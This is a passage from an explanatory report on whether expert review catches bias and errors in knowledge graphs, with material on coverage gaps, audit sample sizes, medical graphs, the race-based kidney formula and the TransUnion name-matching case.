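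Errors of omission are harder to assess. The expert failed to record 59 of the 109 interactions that the software had missed, and the students failed to record 43 to 49. The expert's F1 was 0.80 in the first round, without suggestions, and 0.54 in the round with suggested interactions. The suggestions may have drawn attention away from the rest of the text, but fatigue or harder labels could explain part of the fall, because the expert scored only 0.66 in a final round without suggestions, on different labels.

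## Which biases can a reviewer see, and which stay hidden?

A reviewer can reject every wrong triple and still approve a biased graph, because some biases exist only as patterns across many triples or as missing triples. The table shows which kind of review can find each kind of bias.

| Kind of bias | Visible in a single triple? | Review that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| False or stereotyped claim about a group | Often | Checking whether the claim is true, and not only whether the source makes it |
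| Wrong entity | Yes, with the source passage | Reading the triple beside its passage |
| Error-rate disparity | No | An audit with enough triples from each group |
| Coverage bias | No | Comparison with outside statistics |
| Biased ontology | Rarely | Review of the types and relations themselves |

Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, surveyed 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs. They describe how bias can enter a graph during construction through the people who contribute triples, the people who design the ontology, and the extraction software. All three have already had their effect by the time a reviewer sees a triple.

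### Stereotypes and mistaken identities

Whether a reviewer catches a claim such as "women exaggerate pain" depends on what the reviewer is told to check. Reviewers who judge only whether the source supports the triple should approve this claim if the source makes it.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used human annotators to screen associations with social groups one at a time. Of 140 candidates drawn from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, 60 passed. However, the annotators judged whether people perceive the association, not whether it is true. The 60 may therefore include many stereotypes that reviewers with different instructions would have rejected.

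Triples that are each true can also form a stereotype together. In *WikiBias*, Stranisci, Lai and colleagues took the English Wikipedia pages of about 106,000 writers and extracted events linking the writers to other people. The most common event for Western men was "wrote", and for Western women it was "married". Marriages made up 1.7% of the events for women and 0.8% of those for men. A reviewer has no reason to reject a correct triple about a marriage, so the pattern appears only when someone counts the triples by group.

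Wrong entities are easier to find if the reviewer can see the text. Three members of the team checked about 1,000 sentences and judged 84.5% of the extracted triples correct. One of the wrong triples came from the biography of the writer Iris Dexter, where the software mistook her pen name, Margot Parker, for another person. A reviewer who reads the sentence can see that Margot Parker is a pen name and catch the mistake, but one who sees only two linked names probably can't. Neither reviewer could tell from this one triple whether the software confuses women's names more often than men's.

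### When one group's facts are wrong more often

Extraction software has made more mistakes with some groups' names than with others'. Kraft and Usbeck describe a test in which researchers put male and female names from 139 years of census data into template sentences such as "[name] is going to school". CoreNLP, a program that finds names in text, made more errors with the female names. In a similar test of several programs, non-white names got lower scores on average than white ones. Only the names changed, so the software must have caused the difference. Today's language models may do better, but a team can test them the same way.

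A disparity may affect only some relations. In *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction* (2019), software extracted birth dates and birthplaces equally well for men and women. But the software found the *spouse* relation more reliably for men, according to Kraft and Usbeck. An audit of birthplaces alone would have missed this disparity.

A normal audit usually contains too few triples about a small group to reveal a disparity. One of the film graph audits by Gao and colleagues covered 174 triples. If 2% of a graph's facts are about a particular group, a random sample of that size contains three or four of them on average. Even if all four are correct, the Wilson interval for the group's accuracy runs from 51% to 100%.

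The graph's overall precision also hides the problem. Suppose 50% of the triples about this group are correct, compared with 90% of the rest. The precision of the whole graph is then 89.2%, when it would be 90% if the group's triples were as accurate as the others.

To compare two groups, auditors need roughly this many triples from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

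Here p₁ and p₂ are the precision for each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so auditors will report a gap 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so they will detect a real gap of the assumed size 80% of the time. To tell 90% precision from 80%, they need about 200 triples per group (7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196). To tell 90% from 85%, they need about 680.

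If a group has 2% of the facts, a simple random sample needs about 10,000 triples to include 200 about that group. An audit stratified by group draws 200 from each group separately, so 400 are enough for two groups. At the film rates, with a new entity for every triple, checking them takes about 8 hours instead of 194.

Martinelli and colleagues' audit of entity links in a real graph found differences in accuracy between types of entity, not between groups of people. The case for stratifying by social group rests mainly on the arithmetic and the tests with names.

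Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, and guessing from names can hide the gap they are looking for. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested tools that guess race from names on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The study used voter records, not a knowledge graph. When they treated each tool's best guess as the truth, they underestimated the gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool.

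Guessing which group people belong to shrinks the measured accuracy gap between groups, because each guessed group includes members of the other. Suppose triples are 90% correct for one group and 80% correct for another of equal size. If the guesses are wrong for one in five people in each group, the audit will measure 88% and 82%. The gap falls from ten points to six, and the auditors need about 550 triples per group to detect it instead of 200.

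Leaving out people a tool can't classify causes a different error. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and older Black voters were especially likely to go unlabelled. As a result, the age gap between white and Black voters appeared to be about ten years when it was 4.3. Auditors should therefore use self-reported groups where they can, and check how many people have no label.

### When the missing facts are mostly about one group

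Suppose there are 1,000 true facts about men and 1,000 about women, and a graph contains 800 of the facts about men and 400 of the facts about women. All 1,200 triples are correct.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Triples in the graph | 800 | 400 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

A perfect reviewer would approve every triple, leaving the gap in recall at 40 percentage points. Reviewers who can only accept or reject triples can't add the missing facts, so they could narrow the gap only by rejecting correct facts about men. Comparing precision between the groups, as in a stratified audit, wouldn't reveal the gap either.

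Something similar happened when Stranisci and colleagues added their extracted events to facts from Wikidata. The table shows the average number of links to other people among writers who have at least one, and each group's share of all the links.

| Writers | Links per writer, before | After | Share of links, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3 | 33.1 | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Western women | 2.1 | 23.8 | 25.6% | 20.5% |
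| Transnational men | 2.1 | 25.0 | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Transnational women | 1.9 | 22.0 | 2.7% | 3.0% |

("Transnational" covers many writers born in former colonies, as well as members of ethnic minorities in Western countries.)

Extraction added a great deal about every group. For example, it raised the share of Western women with at least one link from 30% to 83%. But it added more about men, so a small gap between Western men and women became large. It's unclear from the counts whether men's pages mention more people or the software missed more of the people on women's pages. To find out, someone would have to annotate a sample of each group's pages from scratch and calculate recall.

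A gap like this can spread if a team uses the graph to train its next extraction software. *Dissecting Biases in Relation Extraction* (Stranisci) examined the training data and predictions of such software, and reports that the bias against underrepresented groups compounds. Having experts approve every triple in the training data wouldn't prevent this.

Comparisons with outside figures have revealed coverage gaps in several large graphs. *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (2021) reports that Wikidata over-represented white people and citizens of European and North American countries, including among scientists and engineers. Kraft and Usbeck cite a count in which 70% of the people in Wikidata were male and 20% female. They also cite a comparison with population density in which DBpedia under-represented several countries and continents.

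It is hard to choose the right figures to compare a graph with. Kraft and Usbeck point out that a graph with only male US presidents is accurate. It appears to lack women when compared with the population, but no facts are missing, so a list of all the presidents would be a better test of coverage. But Kraft and Usbeck also warn against using such a graph, however complete, to predict who can become president, because software could learn from it that women can't.

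### Auditing a graph drawn from a language model

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, looked for such skews in GPTKB v1.5, a graph of about 100 million triples. Its builders asked GPT-4.1 for facts about one entity, then about the entities in the answers, and so on. The graph therefore has no source passages, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence.

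The nationalities in the graph are very different from those of the world's population:

| Nationality | Share in GPTKB | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% |

Relative to population, Americans appear in the graph about 37 times as often as Indians. Many of the people in the graph are dead, so today's population is only a rough benchmark, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. But the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The graph's cities are also skewed toward the United States, which has 32% of them.

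The figures on gender are harder to interpret. The graph has about 196,000 triples stating that someone is female and 168,000 stating that someone is male, or 1.16 women for every man. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "selective gender debiasing", meaning that GPT-4.1 favours women in some contexts, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it.

Only about 22% of the people in the graph have a stated gender, and the model may state gender more often for women. Suppose a graph had 1,000 men and 500 women, and stated the gender of 15% of the men and 36% of the women. It would contain 150 gender triples for men and 180 for women, so it would seem to include more women even though it had twice as many men. Ghosh and colleagues call ChatGPT's claim to know of more men than women false, but counts of stated gender can't show whether it is.

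Occupations show gender skews in both directions. Among people with a stated gender, there were 39.5 women per man among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers, which fits traditional stereotypes, but there were also about three women per man among politicians. A reviewer who checked these triples one at a time could find all of them correct.

Some comparisons revealed almost no gap. The graph records more members of the US Democratic Party than of the Republican Party, but positive facts, such as awards, were almost equally common per member, at 0.359 for Democrats and 0.361 for Republicans.

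Ghosh and colleagues also had a language model judge a sample of triples using web search results, and it rated 75% as true. They report accuracy by subject, from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations, but not by gender or nationality. The audit therefore shows differences in coverage, but not whether triples about Indians are wrong more often than triples about Americans.

### What the ontology cannot express

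GPTKB also shows how a choice of categories can distort a count. It lists *actress* as a separate occupation, used more than 11,000 times for people with a stated gender, all of them women. Under *actor*, there are about three women for every 100 men. A search for actors would miss most of the women, yet a reviewer would have good reason to approve a triple stating that a particular woman is an actress.

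Other choices carry political or social judgments. Kraft and Usbeck mention rules about how many spouses a person can have, and the choice between classing somebody as a terrorist or a protester. Metilli and Paolini, in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, warn that implicit biases in data about people can lead to applications that discriminate, particularly against trans and non-binary people.

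A reviewer may notice when a category fits a fact badly, but never sees a fact that was left out because no category fit it. One biography that Stranisci and colleagues processed describes how a man named Liang introduced the Vietnamese writer Phan Bội Châu to prominent politicians. Wikidata had no relation for introducing one person to another, so software that could use only Wikidata's relations would have dropped the fact, leaving no triple to review.

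A team can find such gaps by taking real cases, trying to write each one as triples, and recording what doesn't fit. Kraft and Usbeck describe a medical example in which researchers analysed real incidents and compared the ontology with outside vocabularies. The researchers found that gaps in the ontology led to under-reporting of race-related incidents, and they were able to suggest remedies. This is good evidence for the method, although it comes from a single project.

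The people an ontology describes could help choose the cases and judge the categories. A non-binary person is likely to notice immediately if a form offers only *male* and *female*. Kraft and Usbeck recommend recruiting authors and annotators from varied social groups, but their advice is not the result of a trial. None of the studies described here compared an ontology reviewed by affected people with one reviewed only by technical experts.

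### How small errors distort later analysis

Researchers often use a graph to study a whole community, for example to measure how closely its members are connected. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) tested how extraction errors affect such results. They used 15 social registers (directories of wealthy or prominent people and their clubs) from Denver, 13 parts of the southern United States, and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). Each triple linked a person to a club. For each register, they built 28 graphs using different combinations of text-recognition software and language models, and compared them with a gold standard.

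The errors made these communities look more fragmented than they were. The table shows the average error in three measures: separate networks (sets of people and clubs with no link to the rest), communities (closely connected clusters), and shared membership (the proportion of all pairs of people who belong to the same club).

| F1 of the graph | Separate networks | Communities | Shared membership |
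|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or higher | +47% | +13% | −5% |
| 0.84 to 0.92 | +72% | +26% | −14% |
| 0.76 to 0.84 | +179% | +72% | −21% |
| 0.40 to 0.76 | +270% | +134% | −40% |

Misspelled names were one cause, because they created extra people and clubs. Suppose a woman belongs to four clubs, and the software misspells her name in one entry. The graph now contains two women, one in three clubs and the other in the fourth. If she was the only link between the fourth club and the others, that link disappears. In a sample of wrong triples from the Denver graphs, 67% contained a minor spelling error that created a new entity.

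A reviewer can correct a misspelled name by checking the source page. If they see only the triple, they have no reason to doubt a plausible name, and they won't notice that the graph contains two nearly identical entries for the same person. To find duplicates, someone has to compare entities with one another.

Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of 0.92 as a rough threshold for reliable analysis, because most measures were off by less than 8% on average when F1 was higher than that. Even then, estimates were less accurate for small groups. The estimated sizes of the ten largest clubs were off by 4% on average, compared with 15% for all clubs. A single wrong triple affects the estimate for a club with four members much more than for one with 100.

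The study did not compare social groups. But if software misreads one group's names more often, that group will probably look less connected than it is, and an analyst could mistake this for a fact about its members. This would be hard to correct with a simple simulation. The most common simulated errors did not reproduce the general direction of the distortions, and simulations designed to resemble the real mistakes exaggerated the distortions at least fourfold.

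### Reviewers as a source of bias

Reviewers can add their own bias, particularly if they have similar backgrounds. *Data Bias Management* (2023) notes that in crowdsourced projects about 1% of users typically make most of the contributions, and that Wikidata reflects its unbalanced population of contributors. Kraft and Usbeck report that most Wikipedia authors are white men, and Wikipedia is closely tied to Wikidata and DBpedia.

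Reviewers may demand stronger proof for facts about unfamiliar subjects. A reviewer may approve a triple about a famous local scientist from memory, but reject an equally good one about a foreign scientist because the source is in a language they can't read. Suppose the reviewers of the graph with 800 facts about men and 400 about women wrongly reject 5% of the facts about men and 20% of those about women. That leaves 760 and 320, and the gap in recall grows from 40 points to 44. Every remaining triple is correct, so an audit of precision would not reveal the reviewers' bias.

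Kraft and Usbeck report that women face higher barriers to getting a Wikipedia biography. This is the closest evidence, but it concerns the decision to write about a person at all, so it doesn't show how strictly experts judge single triples. A team could test its own reviewers by having them check triples known to be correct and comparing the rejection rates for each group.

Reviewers who write or edit descriptions may also add stereotypes. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) had crowdworkers describe images of people. The workers used more abstract language for people who fitted a stereotype; they might, for instance, call a female nurse "caring" instead of describing what she is doing. Showing them popular tags for the image made the bias worse. The experiment used images, not triples, but a review tool that displays other people's answers could have a similar effect.

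When a fact is contested, the answer can depend on who reviews it. In *Implicit Bias in Crowdsourced Knowledge Graphs*, Demartini (2019) asked crowd contributors whether Catalonia is part of Spain. Kraft and Usbeck report that the answers differed widely and that Demartini recommends asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds.

Majority voting makes this problem worse. If 70% of the available reviewers hold one view and 30% another, a majority vote of three reviewers picked at random will favor the larger group's view 78% of the time. With nine reviewers, this rises to 90%. Adding reviewers from the same pool therefore makes the minority view less likely to enter the graph.

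Morales Tirado, Oelen and colleagues (2020), in a chapter of *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation*, propose a way to separate factual errors from differences of opinion. Contributors agree or disagree with a statement and give details such as their nationality or education. Software then ranks statements by how much contributors disagree, and selected reviewers decide whether each dispute involves a mistake. If it does, they correct the graph; otherwise, the graph keeps both views, along with information about who holds them.

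The proposal includes a plan to test this on the question of whether Palestine is an independent country, possibly with half of the contributors from Arab countries, but it reports no results. The method would also miss a false belief that all the contributors share, because the belief would cause no disagreement and would rank near the bottom. Recruiting contributors from different backgrounds reduces this risk only if their backgrounds differ in ways that matter to the question.

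Once people have measured a bias, they also have to decide what to do about it. With 800 facts about men and 400 about women, a team could search for more facts about women, warn users about the gap, or delete facts about men to even the numbers. Deleting facts would hide the gap by making the graph less complete. *Data Bias Management* treats the choice of who makes such adjustments as another source of bias, and argues that the data should reflect it. For a knowledge graph, that could mean recording who changed what and why, so later users can judge the correction as well as the original facts.

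## What has expert review achieved in medical knowledge graphs?

A wrong triple can do more harm in a medical graph than in a graph of films, because software may use it to warn doctors about a prescription or to suggest a diagnosis. A false drug interaction could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. If the graph lacks a real side effect or interaction, as with the warfarin warning missing from the darvexin graph, the software gives no alert. If doctors test one group for a disease more often than others, a graph built from their records may link the disease to that group even if it is equally common elsewhere.

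When developers say experts validated a medical graph, they may mean only that experts checked a sample and found most of it correct. Many studies support that claim. The claim that the experts' corrections improved the graph is stronger, and the claim that patients fared better as a result is stronger still. None of the studies described here measured a medical graph's accuracy before and after review, and none tested whether review helped patients.

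### From papers and patient records to triples

SemMedDB is a graph of more than 96 million triples from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. Its extraction software, SemRep, applies hand-written rules to the abstracts. It first matches phrases to concepts in a collection of medical vocabularies, then identifies words that signal a relation, such as the verb "treat". Finally, it checks the triple against its ontology.

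Newer graphs are built with language models. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a model 50 times on each abstract and kept the triples that appeared in at least 60% of the runs. The resulting graph has almost three million triples.

Patient records are harder to use, because they rarely state that a disease causes a symptom. Software has to infer this from which diseases and symptoms occur together. Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, did this with 273,174 visits to a hospital emergency department, covering 156 diseases and 491 symptoms. Their best method, called noisy OR, assumes that each disease a patient has gets a separate chance to cause a symptom:

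P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − leak) × f₁ × f₂ × …

Each f is the chance that one of the patient's diseases does not cause the symptom, and the leak is the chance that the symptom appears without any of them. Suppose flu does not cause a fever 30% of the time, mononucleosis does not cause one 40% of the time, and the leak is 5%. A patient with both diseases then has a fever with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 89%. The software estimates every f from the records and links a disease to a symptom when 1 − f is high enough.

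Analyzing all of a patient's diseases together prevents some false links. Two simpler methods, which analyzed one disease at a time, suggested bone loss as a symptom of shingles. Both conditions are common in old people, but shingles doesn't cause bone loss.

### What experts found in samples

*Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* compares SemRep's output with a gold standard of 1,371 triples from 500 sentences. Precision was 55% and recall 34% under strict marking. They rose to 69% and 42% when the scorers accepted interchangeable concepts and allowed for mistakes in the gold standard. Matching phrases to the right concepts caused 27% of the errors, more than any other step. In a separate test on chemicals that cause diseases, precision was 90% but recall was only 24%.

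If the 69% applied to all of SemMedDB, about 30 million of its triples would be wrong. Experts can't review that many, so researchers often filter them automatically. *SemaTyP*, a method for finding new uses for drugs, dropped every triple that SemRep extracted only once, which cut the number of triples from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. This probably removes many errors, but it also removes true findings that only one paper reports.

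Samples from recent graphs look better. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a graph that language models extracted from drug leaflets, and *Liver cancer knowledge graph construction* describes one built from Chinese patient records. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), a language model inferred links between medical concepts.

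| Graph | Reviewers | Triples judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedKGent | Two PhD-level reviewers | 2,767 | Each found more than 86% valid |
| MEDAKA | Human evaluators | 3,549 | 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct, 0.9% wrong |
| Liver cancer | Clinical experts | 490 | 93.5% correct |
| Medical concepts | Two clinicians | 50 | Average rating of 4.84 out of 5 |

These results are not directly comparable, because the reviewers answered different questions. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers read each triple beside its abstract and counted "likely correct" as valid. A triple could therefore pass even if the paper was wrong. The reviewers also judged the triples before the software merged duplicates and resolved conflicts, so the finished graph may be more or less accurate than the sample.

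The liver cancer experts set aside ten triples that lacked enough context to judge and compared the rest with clinical guidelines. They found 6 of 88 drug recommendations wrong, or about one in 15. That error rate is good for extraction software but far too high for a tool that recommends drugs without further checks.

The smallest sample leaves the most doubt. It contained five links from each of the ten most common relation types, so it can't be used to judge rarer ones. The ratings varied so little that the two clinicians can't both have called any link "wrong". But even if all 50 links were correct and came from a simple random sample, the lower bound of the Wilson interval for accuracy would be 93%.

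Missing facts got less attention than wrong ones. The MEDAKA team checked recall on only ten leaflets because of the cost.

### When the checked graph is the yardstick

Google's health graph, which supplied the boxes of symptoms and treatments beside search results, received unusually thorough review. Google combined data mining with checks by physicians, and in 2015 Kapil Parakh, a cardiologist on the project, told Popular Science that "each fact is validated by 11 doctors".

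Rotmensch and colleagues used this graph to score theirs, and also asked physicians to rate both. One physician rated the suggested symptoms for every disease, and a second rated those for 15 diseases to test agreement. Neither knew which graph a suggestion came from. They rated each symptom as "always happens", "sometimes happens", "rarely happens" or "never happens", and every rating except "never happens" counted as correct.

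At a recall of 50%, the hospital graph's precision was 23% when scored against Google's graph and 87% when scored by physicians. Google's doctors had checked the facts in that graph but had not tried to list every symptom, so the comparison counted many true links as errors. For example, Google's graph did not list a sore throat as a symptom of middle ear infection.

The physicians' ratings were also generous, because a symptom that "rarely happens" counted as correct. The recall measure covered only symptoms that at least one graph had suggested, so symptoms that every graph missed did not lower it.

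Doctors can disagree even about carefully checked facts, such as the symptoms of gallstones. Google's graph listed 13 symptoms, and evaluators rated three of them (pain between the shoulder blades, night pain and flatulence) as "never happens". The 13 symptoms that noisy OR ranked highest all passed, although some were as vague as "pain". Rotmensch and colleagues explain that gallstone pain isn't precisely between the shoulder blades, but that a patient might describe it that way. Such a link may therefore help a patient searching the web, even if it is too imprecise for a doctor.

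Facts can also be correct but too few to be useful. In *Evaluation of Online Consumer Health Information for Idiopathic Scoliosis*, physicians scored Google's top-ranked websites for this curvature of the spine, along with Google's own panel. The panel came last with 15.67 points out of 70, while the best website got 62.67 out of 75. The scores measured how well each source informed patients, so a short panel could do badly without containing any false statements.

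The hospital graph also had gaps. About a third of the symptoms in Google's graph appeared fewer than ten times in the records, so the software dropped them. One was the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which staff had spelled in many ways.

### Did review improve the graphs?

Rotmensch and colleagues propose that a clinician review the hospital graph and reject its wrong links. The graph had 85% precision at 60% recall, so the clinician would discard fewer than two links in ten. They calculate that this would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%.

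This projection assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. If the clinician instead kept 90% of the correct links and rejected 80% of the wrong ones, like the reviewers in the earlier model, precision would rise to 96%, but recall would fall to 54%. The graph might still be better for many purposes, but confirming that would require a trial with new reviewers. When Tsaneva and colleagues ran such a trial on computer science triples, the reviewers removed more correct triples than wrong ones.

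Physicians also helped to evaluate KGen, a tool that extracts triples from biomedical papers (Rossanez, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020, *KGen*). Two physicians wrote 50 triples by hand from the conclusions of six abstracts on Alzheimer's disease. The software extracted 336, but only 17 triples appeared in both sets. For each abstract, the shared triples made up 2% to 10% of all distinct triples.

The comparison measures how differently people and software summarise a text, not how often the software is right, so this low overlap doesn't mean that most of the software's triples were wrong. KGen breaks phrases into small pieces and adds triples too obvious for a physician to write, such as "prevention strategies are a kind of strategy". The physicians also drew conclusions that the text only implied, such as that a certain ultrasound treatment is an option for managing tremor.

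The physicians then looked at graphs drawn from single sentences, without knowing that software had made them. They noticed that one graph wrongly treated "diabetes mellitus" as a kind of "mellitus". Rossanez and colleagues suggest ways to prevent this error, but they did not have the physicians correct the graphs and then measure the improvement.

For *MAGR-TCM*, a system for gynecology in traditional Chinese medicine, an expert panel reviewed all 741 case records that software had structured, and fixed missing entities and inconsistent relations. According to the paper, this effectively eliminated the risk of systematic errors and invented facts. Reviewing every record is much stronger than a spot check, and very likely removed some mistakes. To find out how many remained, other experts would need to check a sample without seeing the panel's decisions.

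### Older patients and the hospital graph

In *Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs*, Chen, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) used the same emergency records to build a separate graph from each group's visits, then compared each graph with Google's. The score in the table summarises precision across different levels of recall, and a perfect graph scores 1.

| Patients | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|
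| Everyone | 273,174 | 0.34 |
| Under 21 | 15,467 | 0.20 |
| 21 to 44 | 97,510 | 0.30 |
| 45 to 64 | 90,739 | 0.31 |
| 65 to 84 | 51,550 | 0.24 |
| 85 or older | 17,909 | 0.17 |
| Women | 149,047 | 0.32 |
| Men | 124,128 | 0.31 |

The graphs for women and men scored about the same, but those for the youngest and oldest patients scored much lower. Chen and colleagues point to small samples as one cause. Sample size can't be the only cause, because the graph for patients aged 85 or older scored lower than the one for patients under 21, even though the older group had more visits. Older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes it harder to work out which disease caused which symptom.

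The evaluation may also have put some groups at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues scored every group against the same list of symptoms from Google's graph. If a disease causes confusion in older patients instead of the usual pain, a correct link to confusion could count as an error. Physicians would have to rate the links for each age group to separate real mistakes from gaps in Google's graph.

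These scores also don't measure how well the combined graph works for each group, since Chen and colleagues built a separate graph for each one. Their analysis of the combined graph comes closer to measuring this. Among the 50 diseases with the lowest F1, 12 had an unusually high or low share of female patients, compared with 4 of the 50 diseases with the highest. Giving the software each patient's age and sex left the overall score at 0.34.

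### Results beyond the graph

Even a graph with many errors can be useful for prediction. *Adverse Drug Event Prediction Using Noisy Literature-Derived Knowledge Graphs* (Dasgupta, Jayagopal and colleagues, 2021) used SemMedDB to predict which drugs cause which side effects. The software turned each drug and disease into a list of numbers based on its links in the graph, and a second program learned from known side effects which drug-disease pairs to expect.

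They then gave more weight to triples that SemRep had extracted often and whose names it had matched with high confidence. In one test on 487 pairs of drugs and possible side effects, this raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.92. No expert had removed any triples, so the gain came entirely from the machine's confidence scores. The side effects in the test were already known, and the abstracts in SemMedDB may have reported some of them, so predicting a new side effect would probably be harder.

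Zhang and colleagues tested their graph on medical exam questions. On one set, giving GPT-3.5 Turbo facts from the graph raised its accuracy from 60% to 68%. That is an old model, and newer ones may gain less because they already encode more medical knowledge. More importantly, the test compared answers with and without the graph, but measuring the value of review would require comparing answers using the graph before and after review. Zhang and colleagues also state that their work is not clinical validation.

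According to the SemRep paper, a research platform that combines SemMedDB with other medical data proposed possible treatments for a five-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder, and his quality of life improved significantly. This is the only claim here about a patient. It is encouraging for using such graphs to find ideas, but it is a single case without a comparison, and it didn't test expert review.

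A trial of expert review could give some clinics a prescribing tool based on a reviewed graph and others the same tool based on the unreviewed graph, then count harmful drug combinations in each group. It would have to track what doctors actually prescribed, because they may ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones, as the physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT did.

### When experts share the error

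Reviewers who check triples against papers and guidelines will approve mistakes that those sources contain. A well-known example is a standard formula, published in 2009, for estimating how well the kidneys filter blood. It used the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

The number came from the studies behind the formula, in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. Many doctors attributed this to greater muscle mass, though the evidence for this was weak. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body.

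The adjustment could change a patient's treatment. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the patient was Black, the formula raised the estimate to 20.9, and they had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that doesn't use race. From 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. On average, the new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. But unlike the old one, it gives the same result to two people with the same age, sex and creatinine level, whatever their race.

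Expert review might not have caught the problem in a graph built in 2015, though this is partly guesswork because none of the studies above asked a panel to review a triple with this problem. A triple stating that the formula adjusts for Black race correctly described standard practice, so a reviewer should have approved it. A triple stating that Black patients have better kidney function at the same creatinine level would also have matched the guidelines, and a reviewer would have had to question the guidelines to object to it.

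Some doctors did question them, but a consensus rule could easily have hidden their doubts. Suppose 11 doctors check the triple and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting. A majority would reject it only about 1% of the time, but at least one doctor would object 91% of the time. A graph that recorded single objections would therefore have had a good chance of flagging the triple. In practice the chance would be lower, because doctors who learned from the same textbooks tend to miss the same errors. The team would also have to investigate many objections to triples that were fine.

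Automatic checks can make a shared error look even safer. Zhang and colleagues' software raises its confidence in a triple whenever another abstract repeats it:

new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence) × (1 − confidence from the new abstract)

With ten abstracts at 60% each, confidence reaches 99.99%. That would be too high if all ten papers used the 2009 formula, because they would mostly repeat one assumption rather than provide independent evidence. Filtering out triples that appear only once has the same weakness, because it keeps an error repeated across many papers and may drop the first finding that contradicts it.

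Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, tested automatic checks on kidney triples from GPT-4. The checks measure whether a triple sounds plausible, whether its entities have compatible types, and how central those entities are in an ontology of kidney disease. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish current relations from outdated ones. A triple based on the old formula could therefore score well years after doctors abandoned that formula.

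The choice of experts matters for the same reason. The *MAGR-TCM* panel checked whether records complied with the theory of traditional Chinese medicine. Specialists in that tradition are the right people to judge this, but their approval is not evidence that a treatment works. That requires clinical trials. Likewise, kidney specialists could confirm that a graph recorded the 2009 formula correctly. But to find out whether the formula was fair and accurate, researchers had to compare its estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in different groups of patients, and examine what happened to the people whose kidney function it misestimated.

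## Does human review make decisions about people fairer?

Banks, welfare agencies and police forces use software to screen customers, claimants and suspects. The software joins records from several sources through entity linking, and a wrong link attaches one person's history to somebody else.

A court case shows the effect such a link can have, but the stronger evidence on whether human review makes decisions fairer concerns algorithmic scores and recommendations, not knowledge graphs.

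### A name match with a terrorism list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealership ran a credit check with TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies. The report included an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. US businesses generally may not deal with anyone on this list, so the salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

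Ramirez was not on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

TransUnion failed to compare birth dates. According to an earlier appeals court opinion, the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the credit report named the two listed men who supposedly matched Ramirez. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while the report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976. For other records, such as tax liens, TransUnion required at least one identifier besides the name.

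Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that only these 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm required to sue over the accuracy of their files. The software had made the same mistake about the other 6,332, and a later credit check could have revealed any of their false alerts to a business.

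TransUnion had already tightened its matching by then. According to the Ninth Circuit, requiring an exact match of both names cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Even at that rate, nearly every alert can be wrong, because very few people are on the list. Suppose the software checks a million people, ten of whom are on the list. If it finds all ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it produces about 5,000 false alerts, and its precision is 0.2%. TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was correct.

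A person was supposed to catch these mistakes. TransUnion wrote to Ramirez that financial institutions must verify whether a customer with a potential match is really the person on the list. The salesman had a report with all the birth dates on it, but refused to investigate further. He had little reason to, because a business that deals with a listed person can face harsh fines, while Ramirez bore most of the harm from a false match.

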